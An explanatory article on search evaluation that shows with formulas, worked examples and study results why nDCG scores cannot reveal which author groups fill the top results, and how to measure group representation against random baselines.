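# Group representation and nDCG in search results: why a ranking-quality score does not show whose documents fill the top 20

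## What nDCG measures and what group representation measures

Information retrieval is the study of systems that find documents in answer to a query, such as web search engines, library catalogues and the search tools that feed chatbots. Researchers usually grade these systems with normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), a score between 0 and 1 that rises as relevant documents move towards the top of the list. Group representation is how many of the documents in that list come from each group of authors, such as women and men or the members of different parties.

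Suppose a Swiss voter searches for politicians' arguments about raising the retirement age. One system returns 20 arguments, 14 by men and 6 by women. Another returns 20 different arguments, all by men. If every argument is on the subject and the test labels each one only as relevant or not, both lists have an nDCG of exactly 1, the best possible score, because the calculation doesn't take into account who wrote the arguments.

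### How researchers test a retrieval system

The textbook chapter *Evaluation in information retrieval* (2009) describes the standard test of a search system, which needs a collection of documents, a set of queries and a set of relevance judgements. A relevance judgement labels how well a document answers a query, usually with just yes or no, though finer grades exist. The tester runs each query and compares the top k results (the first 20 when k is 20) with the labels.

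The cutoff k is a guess about how far people read. Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005), in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, scored a web search engine at k = 15, which they judged to be slightly past where most users first stop looking.

Relevance labels often come from paid assessors who read the documents. Falk, Waldis and Gurevych (2024), in *Overview of PerpectiveArg2024*, used a cheaper source, arguments that Swiss politicians had written for the voting-advice website SmartVote. They used each political issue as a query and counted an argument as relevant if its author had written it about that issue. This produces a very large relevant pool, the set of all documents that count as relevant to a query. Their 2019 test set had about 6,000 arguments on 15 issues, so each query had about 400 relevant arguments on average. With that many to choose from, a system can favour one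 kind of author in its top 20 without retrieving anything off topic.

An nDCG score depends on the quality of the relevance labels used to compute it. In the web data that Burges and colleagues used, only about 1% of the test documents had a label. The rest earned no credit, so a system lost points whenever it ranked a good but unlabelled page highly. Their best model scored 0.488, and they thought the missing labels partly explained why the scores were so low. Novotna and Harasta (2025), in *Retrieving Semantically Similar Decisions under Noisy Institutional Labels*, derived relevance labels for Czech Constitutional Court decisions from keywords that court staff had assigned inconsistently over three decades. Their better model reached only 0.19 at k = 10. If one system scores 0.5 on one test collection and another scores 0.2 on a different collection, the gap is therefore weak evidence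 that the first system is better. Comparisons make sense between systems tested on the same queries with the same labels.

Most of these systems are embedding retrievers, which turn the query and every document into vectors and return the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. A vector is a long list of numbers. One model that Novotna and Harasta tested turns the factual part of each court decision into 3,072 numbers and measures closeness by the angle between two vectors.

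A reranker is a second model that reorders the results of a first search. *Fairness in Search Systems* (Fang, Singh and Tao, 2024) describes a first search that cuts the whole collection down to a few thousand or a few hundred candidates and a later stage that focuses on ordering them correctly. A reranker cannot bring back a document that the first search missed.

Retrieval-augmented generation passes the top results to a language model, which writes an answer from them. The user may see only the answer, not the results. *Beyond Relevance* (2024) tested retrievers on requests that specify a perspective, such as a news article on terrorism from left-wing or right-wing media, and found that retrievers more sensitive to the requested perspective could also improve what the language model did with the results.

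### The formula, with a list of five results

The score goes back to Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002), in *Cumulated Gain-Based Evaluation of IR Techniques*. They started from two observations about people who read search results. A highly relevant document is worth more to them than a marginally relevant one, and a relevant document is worth less the further down it sits, because they are less likely to get to it. With yes-or-no labels the first observation drops out and only the second does any work. In that case discounted cumulative gain (DCG) is

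$$\mathrm{DCG@}k=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{rel_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

where $rel_i$ is 1 if the document at rank $i$ is relevant and 0 if it is not. The normalised score divides this by the best value that any ranking could have achieved for the query, the ideal DCG:

$$\mathrm{nDCG@}k=\frac{\mathrm{DCG@}k}{\mathrm{IDCG@}k}$$

The weight $1/\log_2(i+1)$ is 1 at the first rank, 0.63 at the second, 0.5 at the third and about 0.23 at the twentieth. Järvelin and Kekäläinen considered dividing by the rank itself but rejected it as too steep for patient readers, because the twentieth result would keep only a twentieth of its value. They proposed the logarithm as a simple way to make the decline gentler. This choice is a convention, and other declining weights would serve the same purpose.

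Here is a list of five results, with the authors' gender added for later use.

| Rank | Author | Relevant? | Weight | Credit earned | Credit in an ideal list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | man | yes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | woman | no | 0.631 | 0 | 0.631 |
| 3 | man | yes | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 4 | man | yes | 0.431 | 0.431 | 0.431 |
| 5 | woman | no | 0.387 | 0 | 0.387 |
| Total | | | | 1.931 | 2.948 |

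The last column assumes that the collection holds at least five relevant documents, so an ideal system could fill all five ranks with them. The nDCG@5 is then 1.931 / 2.948, or about 0.65. Placing the same three relevant documents at ranks 1, 2 and 3 would raise the score only to 0.72.

The ideal list depends on the collection, not on what the system returned. If the collection held only three relevant documents, the ideal DCG would be 1 + 0.631 + 0.5 = 2.131, and the same five results would score 0.91. Järvelin and Kekäläinen insisted on this because some older measures compared a list only with a better ordering of the same results. Under such a measure, a system that found three relevant documents out of hundreds could get a perfect score by ranking those three first.

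Their original formula divided by the logarithm of the rank, without adding 1 as the formula above does. Because the logarithm of 1 is zero, they left the earliest ranks undiscounted. With base 2, ranks 1 and 2 get full credit, and the list in the table scores 0.60 instead of 0.65. The version with $i+1$ appears in Burges and colleagues (2005) and is still in use, for example in Novotna and Harasta. Both papers also replace $rel_i$ with $2^{rel_i}-1$, which gives extra credit to the highest grades. This doesn't change the score for yes-or-no labels, because $2^1-1=1$ and $2^0-1=0$.

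Testers average nDCG over all the queries to get one figure for a whole system. Falk and colleagues also averaged over cutoffs of 4, 8, 16 and 20 results.

Many ranking scores have this form. In *Fairness in Information Access Systems*, Ekstrand, Das and colleagues (2021) write the general form as a sum in which each result's value to the searcher is multiplied by a weight for its rank. They interpret the weight as the chance that a searcher looks that far down. Precision at 20, the fraction of the top 20 documents that are relevant, fits the same form with equal weights on all 20 ranks.

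### Counting groups in the top k

Group representation, in its simplest version, is a count. For a group $G$,

$$n_G=\text{the number of documents in the top } k \text{ whose author belongs to } G$$

and the group's share is $n_G/k$. The two lists about the retirement age have shares of 70% men and 30% women, and of 100% and 0%.

This definition does not include relevance. The five-result list in the table has three men and two women, a 40% share for women that many people would find respectable, yet neither of the women's documents is relevant to the query. Ekstrand and colleagues note that measures of representation are usually built on the assumption that the list is already good for the searcher and that its composition is a separate matter. A group count and a relevance score therefore need to be read together. This problem does not arise in the lists about the retirement age, because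 every document in them is relevant.

A plain count also leaves out rank order. Six women at ranks 1 to 6 give the same figure as six women at ranks 15 to 20, although fewer people will look at the lower ranks. Other measures of representation weight each rank, much as nDCG does.

The group labels need as much care as the relevance labels. Falk and colleagues took gender and age from the politicians' profiles, but they made the "political attitude" categories by dividing up each politician's position on two scales, left to right and liberal to conservative, which SmartVote calculates from a questionnaire. Fang and colleagues point out that group labels can be noisy or missing, and that one person usually belongs to several groups. A top 20 with reasonable numbers of women and over-65s may contain no woman over 65.

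A count of 14 men is not enough to tell whether the system favoured men, because men may have written most of the arguments. The count needs to be compared with a random baseline, which is the number of documents expected from each group if 20 were drawn at random from a stated pool. If men wrote 70% of the relevant arguments, random draws from the relevant pool would average 14 men. The list with 14 men would then match the baseline, and the list with 20 would have a representation deviation of +6.

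### Groups of authors and groups of searchers

"Group fairness in search" can mean fairness to authors, which concerns whose documents the system shows, or fairness to searchers, which concerns who gets good results. Ekstrand and colleagues call these groups providers and consumers. They add a third group, the people the documents are about, such as the men and women pictured in the results of an image search for "CEO". A man can make an image of a woman, so counts of the people pictured and counts of authors may differ.

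*Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics* (2017) studied people who used Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Raw usage and performance figures differed significantly by age and gender. Much of the variation disappeared after the auditors controlled for differences in context. They then found no difference in satisfaction between men and women, and older users seemed slightly more satisfied than younger ones. These findings don't show who wrote the pages Bing returned, since a search engine could serve women and men equally well while showing both groups only pages by men.

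nDCG is a natural tool for questions about searchers. A tester can average it over the queries that women typed, do the same for men, and compare. For questions about authors it is a much less obvious choice, since the whole list gets one score and the authors in it may come from several groups. Papers in both areas nonetheless report "nDCG by group", and a reader has to check which groups they mean.

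The two cases also differ in whether one group's gain requires another's loss. Ekstrand and colleagues observe that better results for one searcher take nothing away from anyone else, so an engineer can improve results for a badly served group without changing them for others. They advise against closing such a gap by making the well-served group's results worse. Places in the top 20, by contrast, are limited. If each document has one author and each author belongs to one of the groups, the group counts always add up to 20, and a system can add a woman's argument to a full list only by dropping someone else's. If the dropped argument is a man's and both arguments are relevant, the group counts change but nDCG does not.

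## Why nDCG does not register who fills the top 20

An nDCG score depends only on the relevance label at each rank and the weight of that rank. If a system replaces one document with another that has the same label, the score does not change, no matter who wrote them.

### The exchange argument

Write $w_i$ for the weight of rank $i$, and $g$ for the credit that a document's label earns (1 or 0 for yes-or-no labels). Suppose document $a$ stands at rank $i$ and the system replaces it with document $b$ from outside the list. The DCG changes by

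$$(g_b-g_a)\,w_i$$

If the system instead swaps $a$ with a document $b$ that already stands lower down, at rank $j$, the DCG changes by

$$(g_b-g_a)(w_i-w_j)$$

Both expressions are zero when the two documents have the same label. The ideal DCG depends only on the labels in the collection, so it doesn't change either.

In *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*, Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020) point out more generally that relevance measures typically ignore how much attention equally relevant documents receive. If $m$ of a collection's $n$ documents are relevant, they count $m!(n-m)!$ optimal rankings of the whole collection, because the relevant documents must come first but both groups can be in any order.

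A search engine has to show one of these rankings, so even a system that scores relevance perfectly must break ties. An embedding retriever breaks them by small differences in vector distance, which can come from wording unrelated to the query.

Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*, measured one such effect for Malt, a freelancing platform. They had a language model write profiles of fictional freelancers, then made a twin for 669 of them that differed only in the words that mark gender. On long project descriptions, two of the retrievers had almost the same nDCG@10, 0.60 for Nomic Embed and 0.61 for Arctic Embed (large). The researchers also scored the direction of the rank changes between French twins, from −1 (the masculine version always gains) to 1 (the feminine version always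 gains). Nomic Embed scored −0.82 and Arctic Embed 0.03. A buyer who compared only the nDCG scores would not have seen this difference. Arctic Embed's balance may come partly from its mostly English training, which could make it less sensitive to French word endings.

### Three perfect lists from 200 relevant arguments

Suppose a political issue has 200 relevant arguments, 140 by men and 60 by women, and relevance is labeled yes or no. The weights of the first 20 ranks sum to 7.04, so the ideal DCG is 7.04. A list of 14 relevant arguments by men and 6 by women has a DCG of 7.04 and an nDCG of 7.04 / 7.04 = 1.000. A list of 20 relevant arguments by men has the same DCG and nDCG.

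The order of the list makes no difference to nDCG either. If the six women are at ranks 1 to 6, their weights sum to 1 + 0.631 + 0.5 + 0.431 + 0.387 + 0.356 = 3.305, or 47% of the total. If they are at ranks 15 to 20, the sum is 1.429, or 20%. If the weights are a fair guide to where readers look, the women receive less than half as much attention at the lower ranks.

| Authors in the top 20 | Ranks of the women | nDCG@20 | Women's share of discounted attention |
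|---|---|---|---|
| 14 men, 6 women | 1 to 6 | 1.000 | 47% |
| 14 men, 6 women | 15 to 20 | 1.000 | 20% |
| 20 men | none | 1.000 | 0% |

Only a measure of exposure, which weights each group's documents by rank, distinguishes the first two lists. Ignoring order, there are about 1.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose 20 of the 200 arguments. All of them have an nDCG of 1.000, and the number of arguments by women in them ranges from 0 to 20.

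### What leaves the most room for a skewed list

How much the gender mix of a perfect top 20 can vary depends mostly on the number of relevant arguments. If an issue had exactly 20 relevant arguments, 14 by men and 6 by women, a perfect list would have to include all six women. With 30 relevant arguments in the same proportions, 21 by men and 9 by women, a perfect list could include anywhere from zero to nine women. About 400 of the Swiss politicians' arguments are relevant to each issue, so the mix can vary far more.

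With yes-or-no labels, any relevant document can replace any other without changing nDCG. Graded labels allow this only between documents of the same grade. Jouanneau and colleagues use grades up to 3, and with the $2^{rel_i}-1$ version of the formula, grade 3 has a gain of 7 and grade 2 a gain of 3. If a query has at least 20 grade-3 documents, replacing the one at rank 1 with a grade-2 document lowers nDCG@20 from 1.000 to about 0.92. The calculation treats their negative grades, which mark mismatches, as zeros.

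The third condition is that scores are near 1. Almost every document in the list is then relevant, so nDCG can vary little, while the group counts can still differ widely. *Too many Relevants* (Voorhees, Craswell and Lin, 2022) describes this ceiling in the 2021 Deep Learning track of TREC, an annual evaluation of search systems. The track used a much bigger collection than in earlier years, and most queries had too many relevant documents. The maximum score was so easy to reach on many queries that measures of the first few ranks could not tell the systems apart. Scores in the Swiss task were also near the ceiling.

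### When nDCG does respond

Leaving out a group lowers nDCG if the system has nothing equally relevant to put in its place. Suppose a query has only 10 relevant arguments, 7 by men and 3 by women. The ideal DCG is now the sum of the first ten weights, 4.54. A system that leaves out the women's arguments does best by placing the seven by men first, which gives a DCG of 3.64, so its nDCG is at most 0.80.

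The score also falls when a preference for one group brings irrelevant documents into the list. If one argument in the earlier list of 20 arguments by men is off topic, nDCG falls from 1.000 to 0.86 when that argument is at rank 1, and to 0.97 when it is at rank 20. An off-topic argument by a woman at the same rank would lower the score by the same amount. A tester who sees the lower score can tell that something irrelevant got in, but not that favouritism was the reason.

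A rule that reserves six places for women lowers nDCG if fewer than six relevant arguments by women are available, and otherwise does not.

### Labels that undervalue one group

So far we have assumed that the relevance labels are correct. If the people who assign them rate one group's documents too low, nDCG does depend on who fills the top 20, and it gives the wrong list a higher score.

If the judges wrongly reject half of the women's arguments among the 200 in the earlier example, 140 arguments by men and 30 by women are labeled "relevant". The ideal DCG is still 7.04, and the list of 20 men still has an nDCG of 1.000. A second list has 14 men and 6 women, with the women at ranks 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18. If the judges rejected the arguments at ranks 3, 9 and 15, this list loses 0.5 + 0.301 + 0.25 in DCG, and its nDCG is 0.85. Every argument in both lists is relevant, but a tester who picks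 the list with the higher score picks the all-male one.

The same mistake distorts the comparison with chance. Women's share of the labelled pool falls from 30% to 18%, so a random draw of 20 from that pool would contain 3.5 women on average instead of 6.

Many search engines infer relevance from clicks, and clicks can carry the same bias. Vardasbi, de Rijke and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Group Membership Bias on the Quality and Fairness*, studied what happens when users are less likely to find an item attractive because of the group it belongs to. They modelled the bias as a multiplier:

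$$P(\text{attractive})=\beta_g\cdot P(\text{relevant})$$

Here $\beta_g$ is 1 for the favoured group and less than 1 for the undervalued one.

They worked out how the damage grows in a simple case where true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and an item is relevant if its score is above 0.5. When $\beta$ is 0.8, an undervalued item needs a true score above 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 for its lowered score to stay above 0.5, and 75% of that group's relevant items meet this bar. When $\beta$ is 0.6, the item needs a true score above 0.833, and only a third of the group's relevant items have one. nDCG falls roughly linearly with this fraction.

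Real scores are less regular, so they also simulated the bias in existing datasets. They multiplied one group's known relevance scores by about 0.8 (mild bias) or 0.6 (severe bias), ranked the items by the reduced scores, and calculated nDCG@10 with the original ones. Without bias, every ranking would have an nDCG@10 of 1. The last column of the table is for a system that allocates exposure according to relevance. It shows the ratio of the undervalued group's exposure to the other group's, as a fraction of the ratio the true scores would give.

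| Dataset | Groups | nDCG@10, mild bias | nDCG@10, severe bias | Relative exposure, severe bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian engineering entrance exam | women and men | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.60 |
| MovieLens film ratings | US and other films | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.60 |
| MovieLens film ratings | high and low box office | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.60 |
| TREC 2019 academic search | authors' citation record | 0.997 | 0.986 | 0.77 |
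| TREC 2020 academic search | authors' citation record | 0.995 | 0.945 | 0.63 |
| Yahoo! web search | split on a numeric feature | 0.987 | 0.885 | 0.64 |
| MSLR web search | split on a numeric feature | 0.975 | 0.780 | 0.63 |

In the film data, severe bias reduced a group's relative exposure by 40% but nDCG by less than 1%. The exchange argument suggests why: a favoured group with plenty of highly rated films can fill the top ten with almost no loss of nDCG. The MSLR result is consistent with this. Its undervalued documents were on average 2.2 times as relevant as the others, so good substitutes were probably scarce, and nDCG fell to 0.78. However, the two web-search datasets have no social groups, so their large losses are weak evidence of how much bias against women or a political party would lower nDCG.

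A ranking model that learns from biased labels picks up some of the bias. On the Yahoo! data, nDCG@10 against the true labels was 0.649 for a model trained on unbiased labels, 0.615 with mild bias and 0.580 with severe bias. On MSLR the figures were 0.320, 0.283 and 0.265.

Vardasbi and colleagues could measure these losses only because they had added the bias themselves and still had the original scores. An ordinary tester has only the biased labels. Every ranking in the table would get a perfect nDCG of 1 against those labels, because each one sorts the items by them.

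An engineer can detect that users favour the first few ranks by showing the same document at several ranks and comparing the clicks. Removing bias against a group is harder, because the same job applicant cannot be shown as a member of two groups. The researchers therefore assumed that the true scores of both groups follow the same distribution across a set of queries, chose the $\beta$ that made the observed scores fit that assumption best, and divided by it. Anyone who rejects the assumption of equal merit has reason to reject the correction too. Under severe bias, the correction raised nDCG on MSLR from 0.780 to 0.966. It failed in two of their 32 web-search set-ups, both with an undervalued group whose true average was 0.3 times the other's.

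Biased labels also undermine many methods for making rankings fairer. *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* (Balagopalan, Jacobs and Biega, 2023) notes that several of these methods allocate exposure in proportion to estimated relevance and assume the estimates are unbiased. With the labels in the example above, such a method would give women too little exposure and report the result as fair.

### How biased human judges are

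The evidence that human relevance judgements carry gender bias is weaker than the simulations might suggest. *Do Perceived Gender Biases in Retrieval Results Affect Relevance Judgements?* (Krieg, Parada-Cabaleiro and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which crowd workers graded documents for six queries, such as "how to become ceo" and "how to easily clean at home". Each document came in a male and a female version. Among the relevant documents, the version that matched the stereotype got the higher average grade for five of the six queries, but none of the five differences was statistically significant. Among the irrelevant documents, it got the higher grade for only three of the six, and the one significant difference favoured the version that went against the stereotype. Vardasbi and colleagues cite this experiment as showing that perceived gender bias affects judgement, but six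 queries are too few to support that claim.

In *Exploring Gender Biases in Information Retrieval Relevance Judgement Datasets*, Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2021) studied MS MARCO, a large collection of queries with human relevance labels that is widely used to train retrievers. They trained a classifier, correct about 86% of the time, to sort queries into female, male and neutral, and selected 1,405 of each. They counted words related to emotions and other psychological traits in the documents that judges had marked relevant. Documents for female queries had more words about anxiety and sadness, while those for male queries had more about anger, power and achievement.

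They conclude that stereotypes are prevalent in the judgements. The comparison leaves out the documents that judges rejected, so it cannot show that the judges introduced the stereotypes. Queries about women and queries about men may concern different subjects, or the available web pages may already differ. The analysis also covers what the documents are about, not who wrote them. *De-Biasing Relevance Judgements for Fair Ranking*, a follow-up by the same group, balanced the labelled data with matched pairs of queries for different genders. Rankers trained on the balanced data showed significantly less gender bias, so the labels do influence what a ranker learns, wherever the differences in them come from.

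### Labels from language models

Language models now produce many relevance labels because they cost far less than human assessors. Jouanneau and colleagues obtained 1.6 million labels this way and checked the model against three human annotators on 80 project-profile pairs. The model's labels matched the annotators' labels about as closely as the annotators' labels matched one another. Eighty pairs are too few to rule out errors that affect one group more than another, and the researchers warn that the labels may not be neutral.

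The most direct test of group effects comes from advertising. In *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o label pairs of a query and an advertisement as good, fair or bad. They then changed only the advertiser's name, which is close to changing the author of a document. The share of "fair" or "bad" labels was 4.9 percentage points lower with a well-known job platform as the advertiser than with a less familiar one. The share of "bad" labels was 1.2 points lower for a large retailer than the average for five others. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, shifted the published figures by undisclosed constants to protect proprietary information, so the differences are more informative than the levels.

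They also varied the group named in the query. A version of the model Qwen-7B, trained to estimate relevance as a probability, rated an engineering job 0.60 higher for "males" than for "females", and a nursing job 0.63 higher for "females". These queries are synthetic and few. Some of the gaps may reflect sensitivity to wording more than to groups, since the engineering job's rating differed by 0.52 between "young adults" and "people aged 22 to 35". The groups describe the person searching, so the results don't show how the model would treat women as authors.

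*Who Gets Cited?* (2025) varied authors' gender in a task where language models chose which papers to cite. GPT-4o favoured men when the candidates were mostly of one gender, but not when the numbers were equal. The other models had no consistent preference. Choosing references differs from labelling relevance, but the result suggests that any bias in labelling will also depend on the model.

Studies disagree about whose opinions the labels resemble. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) compared 23 models with human annotators on three subjective tasks and found that, when given no instructions about demographics, the models best reproduced the judgements of White, college-educated people. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) tested three models on four tasks and found no clear bias towards any gender, race or level of education. Neither study tested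 search relevance, which usually leaves less room for disagreement than, say, whether a comment is offensive.

A labelling model could also disadvantage a group without responding to the group itself. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) found that models respond to a passage's length, even when its meaning stays the same, and to words it shares with the query. If members of one party write shorter arguments or avoid the official name of a policy, their documents could be labelled less relevant. Mohtadi and Demartini (2026), in *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis*, found that models and humans disagree most in certain clusters of similar queries and documents, often where the query concerns policy, asks for a definition or is ambiguous. They didn't test demographic groups, but an average agreement rate could easily hide errors concentrated in one group's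 documents.

The risk is greatest when the retriever and the labelling model share a bias. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) found that GPT-4's labels produced higher nDCG scores than human labels did, and favoured systems similar to GPT-4. If both models undervalue the same authors, the retriever will rank those authors' documents low and the labels will mark them as less relevant, so the low ranking will not reduce nDCG.

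The Swiss task avoids most of this because its labels depend only on which issue a politician was writing about, not on anyone's opinion of the author. If one party or gender is over-represented in a top 20 there, biased relevance judgements are an unlikely cause, and the retriever's choice among equally relevant arguments is a more likely one.

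## Choosing a random baseline and testing the difference

When a top 20 has 16 men and 4 women, the count alone doesn't show where the imbalance came from or whether chance would often produce one as large. Comparing the count with a random baseline can answer both questions, but the answers depend on which documents the baseline is drawn from.

### Which documents to draw from

In a hypothetical collection, men wrote 60% of all arguments and 70% of those about the retirement age. A first search returns 100 relevant candidates on that subject, 80 of them by men, and a reranker selects the final 20.

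| Pool for the random draw | Men in the pool | Men expected in 20 | Deviation of a list with 16 men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole collection | 60% | 12 | +4 |
| Relevant pool | 70% | 14 | +2 |
| Relevant candidates from the first search | 80% | 16 | 0 |

All three deviations are correct. The +4 includes the effects of both the topic and the system, because men wrote more about the retirement age than about other subjects. The +2 measures only the system's choice among relevant documents. The 0 measures only the reranker, which selected documents by men and women in the proportions it received. Removing the imbalance would therefore require changing the first search.

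The candidate pool should contain only relevant documents. If most of the irrelevant candidates were by women, a good reranker would raise the men's share just by discarding irrelevant documents.

Random lists drawn from the relevant pool also suit a comparison with nDCG. Under yes-or-no labels, they match a near-perfect system in quality and can differ from it only in their authors, which is why the Swiss task used random samples of 20 on-topic arguments. Random draws from the whole 2019 test set would average an nDCG of only 0.07. With graded labels, each random list should contain as many documents of each grade as the system's list. Otherwise, a system that selects better documents could appear to favor their authors.

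### Input, ranking and output bias

Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Search Bias*, made a similar division for political searches on Twitter. They gave each tweet a score $s_i$ based on its author's inferred leaning, from −1 (Republican) to +1 (Democratic). For a query $q$ with $n$ matching tweets, the input bias is the average score of all of them:

$$IB(q)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i$$

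The output bias describes the ranked list. If $B(q,i)$ is the average score of the first $i$ results, the output bias at rank $r$ is

$$OB(q,r)=\frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}B(q,i)$$

The first result enters all these running averages, so it counts most. Ranking bias is output bias minus input bias, $RB=OB-IB$. Input bias is the bias readers would see on average if Twitter showed them random matching tweets, so a random ordering has an expected ranking bias of zero.

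The researchers ran 25 queries every ten minutes during a week in December 2015 when both parties held a presidential debate. They saved the top 20 results each time and collected 8.2 million matching tweets as the input.

| Query | Input bias | Output bias | Ranking bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders | 0.55 | 0.71 | +0.16 |
| Hillary Clinton | 0.03 | 0.21 | +0.18 |
| Donald Trump | 0.19 | 0.29 | +0.10 |
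| Jeb Bush | 0.09 | −0.31 | −0.40 |
| republican debate | 0.27 | 0.53 | +0.26 |
| rep debate | 0.40 | 0.31 | −0.09 |

Most of the Democratic leaning in the Sanders results was already in the matching tweets. For Bush, the matching tweets leaned slightly Democratic, but the ranking made the results lean Republican. The last two rows concern the same event, yet the ranking shifted their results in opposite directions.

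A baseline drawn from the whole collection can make the ranking's effect look reversed, as in the Clinton row. A random sample of all tweets had an average score of 0.30. Against that baseline, her results, at 0.21, look tilted towards Republicans, although the ranking had moved them towards Democrats.

Ranking bias shows which stage produced a tilt, but not why. When Kulshrestha and colleagues sorted the Bush tweets by number of retweets alone, they got a ranking bias of −0.46, close to Twitter's −0.40, so popularity could explain most of Twitter's bias. Some of it may also come from a preference for more useful tweets, because their input was every tweet that contained the search words, with no relevance judgements.

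### Targets from outside the collection

A list can match the relevant pool and still look wrong by another standard. If women are half of the electorate, a top 20 with 14 men and 6 women is 4 women short of matching it, even when the list's ranking bias is zero. Other targets from outside the pool are the parties' shares of the vote and an equal share for every group.

Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, show how much the choice of baseline matters. Before the 2024 European Parliament elections, they used automated browsers to run neutral queries, such as "european parliament parties", on Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo from five countries. They saved 1,455 first pages of results and put similar questions to ChatGPT and Copilot. They counted the parties and politicians named in the headlines and web addresses, or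 in the chatbots' answers, and sorted them into five political families. The Swiss task counted who wrote each document, whereas this study counted who was mentioned, so a hostile headline counts as much as a friendly one.

They compared each family's share of mentions with four benchmarks: an equal 20%, its share of mentions in about 21,500 news items, the seats polls projected for it, and the seats it held after the 2019 election. The table gives Google's deviations in percentage points.

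| Political family | Equal shares | News coverage | Polls | 2019 results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical right | +27.8 | +16.8 | +24.5 | +31.8 |
| Mainstream right | +7.2 | −10.4 | −13.5 | −11.7 |
| Greens | −13.9 | −2.6 | −2.0 | −5.9 |
| Mainstream left | −12.8 | −9.3 | −10.6 | −13.4 |
| Radical left | −8.3 | +5.5 | +1.5 | −0.6 |

Google mentioned the radical right more than every benchmark would predict, but the excess was nearly twice as large over the 2019 results as over news coverage. (The paper's main text gives the excess over polls as 30 points, but its appendix gives 24.5.) Google over-represented the mainstream right relative to equal shares and under-represented it relative to every other benchmark. ChatGPT's excess for the radical right was 13.3 points over an equal share but only 2.3 over news coverage, too little to distinguish from chance.

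A companion audit of the 2024 US presidential election found smaller differences, whose sign also depended on the baseline. The Democrats' share of party mentions on Google was 1.0 point below an equal split, 2.6 points above their share of news coverage and 2.3 points below their 2020 result.

None of these benchmarks is a relevant pool. The auditors could not see which pages Google might have returned, so they could not separate input bias from ranking bias. They suggest that user engagement, skilled search-engine optimisation or demand for information about the radical right might explain the excess, but they do not identify the mechanism.

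Some earlier studies used the combined results of several search engines as the norm instead of an outside target. Gezici, Lipani and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Metrics for Measuring Bias in Search Engine Results*, object that the combined results may themselves be biased. The comparison would miss any bias that all the engines share.

### Proportional or equal shares

One argument for proportional shares is that they treat documents alike. In a pool of 147 relevant arguments by men and 63 by women, a random draw gives every argument a 9.5% chance of reaching the top 20. A rule of ten men and ten women gives each woman's argument a 15.9% chance and each man's 6.8%. Someone who thinks an author's gender should not affect a document's chances will object to this rule.

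The argument for going beyond proportional shares is that past inequalities can shape the pool. Cartier van Dissel, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *hyperFA*IR*, give the example of science and engineering, where historical inequalities have left mostly male pools of candidates and selectors often want a result closer to parity. To reflect such a policy, the paper's method gives members of one group extra weight in the random draw, which makes the size of the preference explicit and open to argument.

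Equal shares have a further justification when the groups are opinions. Gezici and colleagues studied Google and Bing news results for 57 controversial questions and took an equal split between the two sides as the ideal. One of their reasons was that many such questions have no answer based on scientific fact, so a majority among the documents doesn't show which side is right. The other was the cost of paying people to label many more articles, which they would have needed to measure the proportions in the wider pool. Only the first reason supports equal shares as an ideal. They recognise that it has limits, and they left out subjects such as the flat Earth, where equal treatment would make the two sides look better matched than the evidence allows.

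Equal shares also depend on how the tester draws the groups. The European audit combined conservatives, liberals and Christian democrats into one group, the mainstream right. If the auditors had counted these separately, there would have been seven groups instead of five, and the combined target for the three would have risen from 20% to 43%. Google gave them about 27% of its mentions, so an apparent excess would have become a shortfall. Proportional targets don't have this weakness, because a merged group's target is the sum of the targets for the groups within it.

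Each group's share of the relevant pool is a better target than an outside one for judging whether a ranker skews results that score well on nDCG, because the ranker had to choose from that pool. An outside target sets a standard for what readers ought to see, and a list may fall short of it because of the ranker, the pool or both.

### How far a random draw strays

Random draws rarely match the pool exactly. If a pool of $N$ documents has $M$ from the group, the number $Y$ in a random draw of $k$ follows the hypergeometric distribution:

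$$P(Y=y)=\frac{\binom{M}{y}\binom{N-M}{k-y}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

With $p=M/N$, the mean is $kp$ and the standard deviation is

$$\sigma=\sqrt{kp(1-p)\,\frac{N-k}{N-1}}$$

If 20 documents are drawn at random from a pool of 210, of which 147 are by men, the mean number by men is 14 and the standard deviation is about 1.95. Only a fifth of random draws contain exactly 14 documents by men, and about 96% contain between 10 and 17, so a single query can reveal only a large skew.

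A simpler formula, the binomial, treats each draw as if the tester put the document back before the next one. The two formulas nearly agree when the pool is large, but Cartier van Dissel and colleagues note that they start to diverge once the list takes more than about 10% of the pool. A top 20 can easily exceed that share of a reranker's candidates. Suppose there are 30 relevant candidates, 21 of them by men. A random top 20 contains 17 or more documents by men 1.8% of the time. The binomial formula gives 10.7%, so a tester who used it would attribute a list with 17 documents by men to chance.

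A test of the total also misses a system that puts all the women at the bottom of the list. Cartier van Dissel and colleagues therefore test the count after every rank, but running more tests creates more chances of a false alarm. To limit false alarms, they generate many random orderings and find the smallest p-value in each, where a p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if only chance were at work. They then set the threshold so that only a chosen share of the random orderings fail. For a pool of 100 with 30 members of the protected group, a threshold of 1.59% at each rank kept the overall false-alarm rate at 10%.

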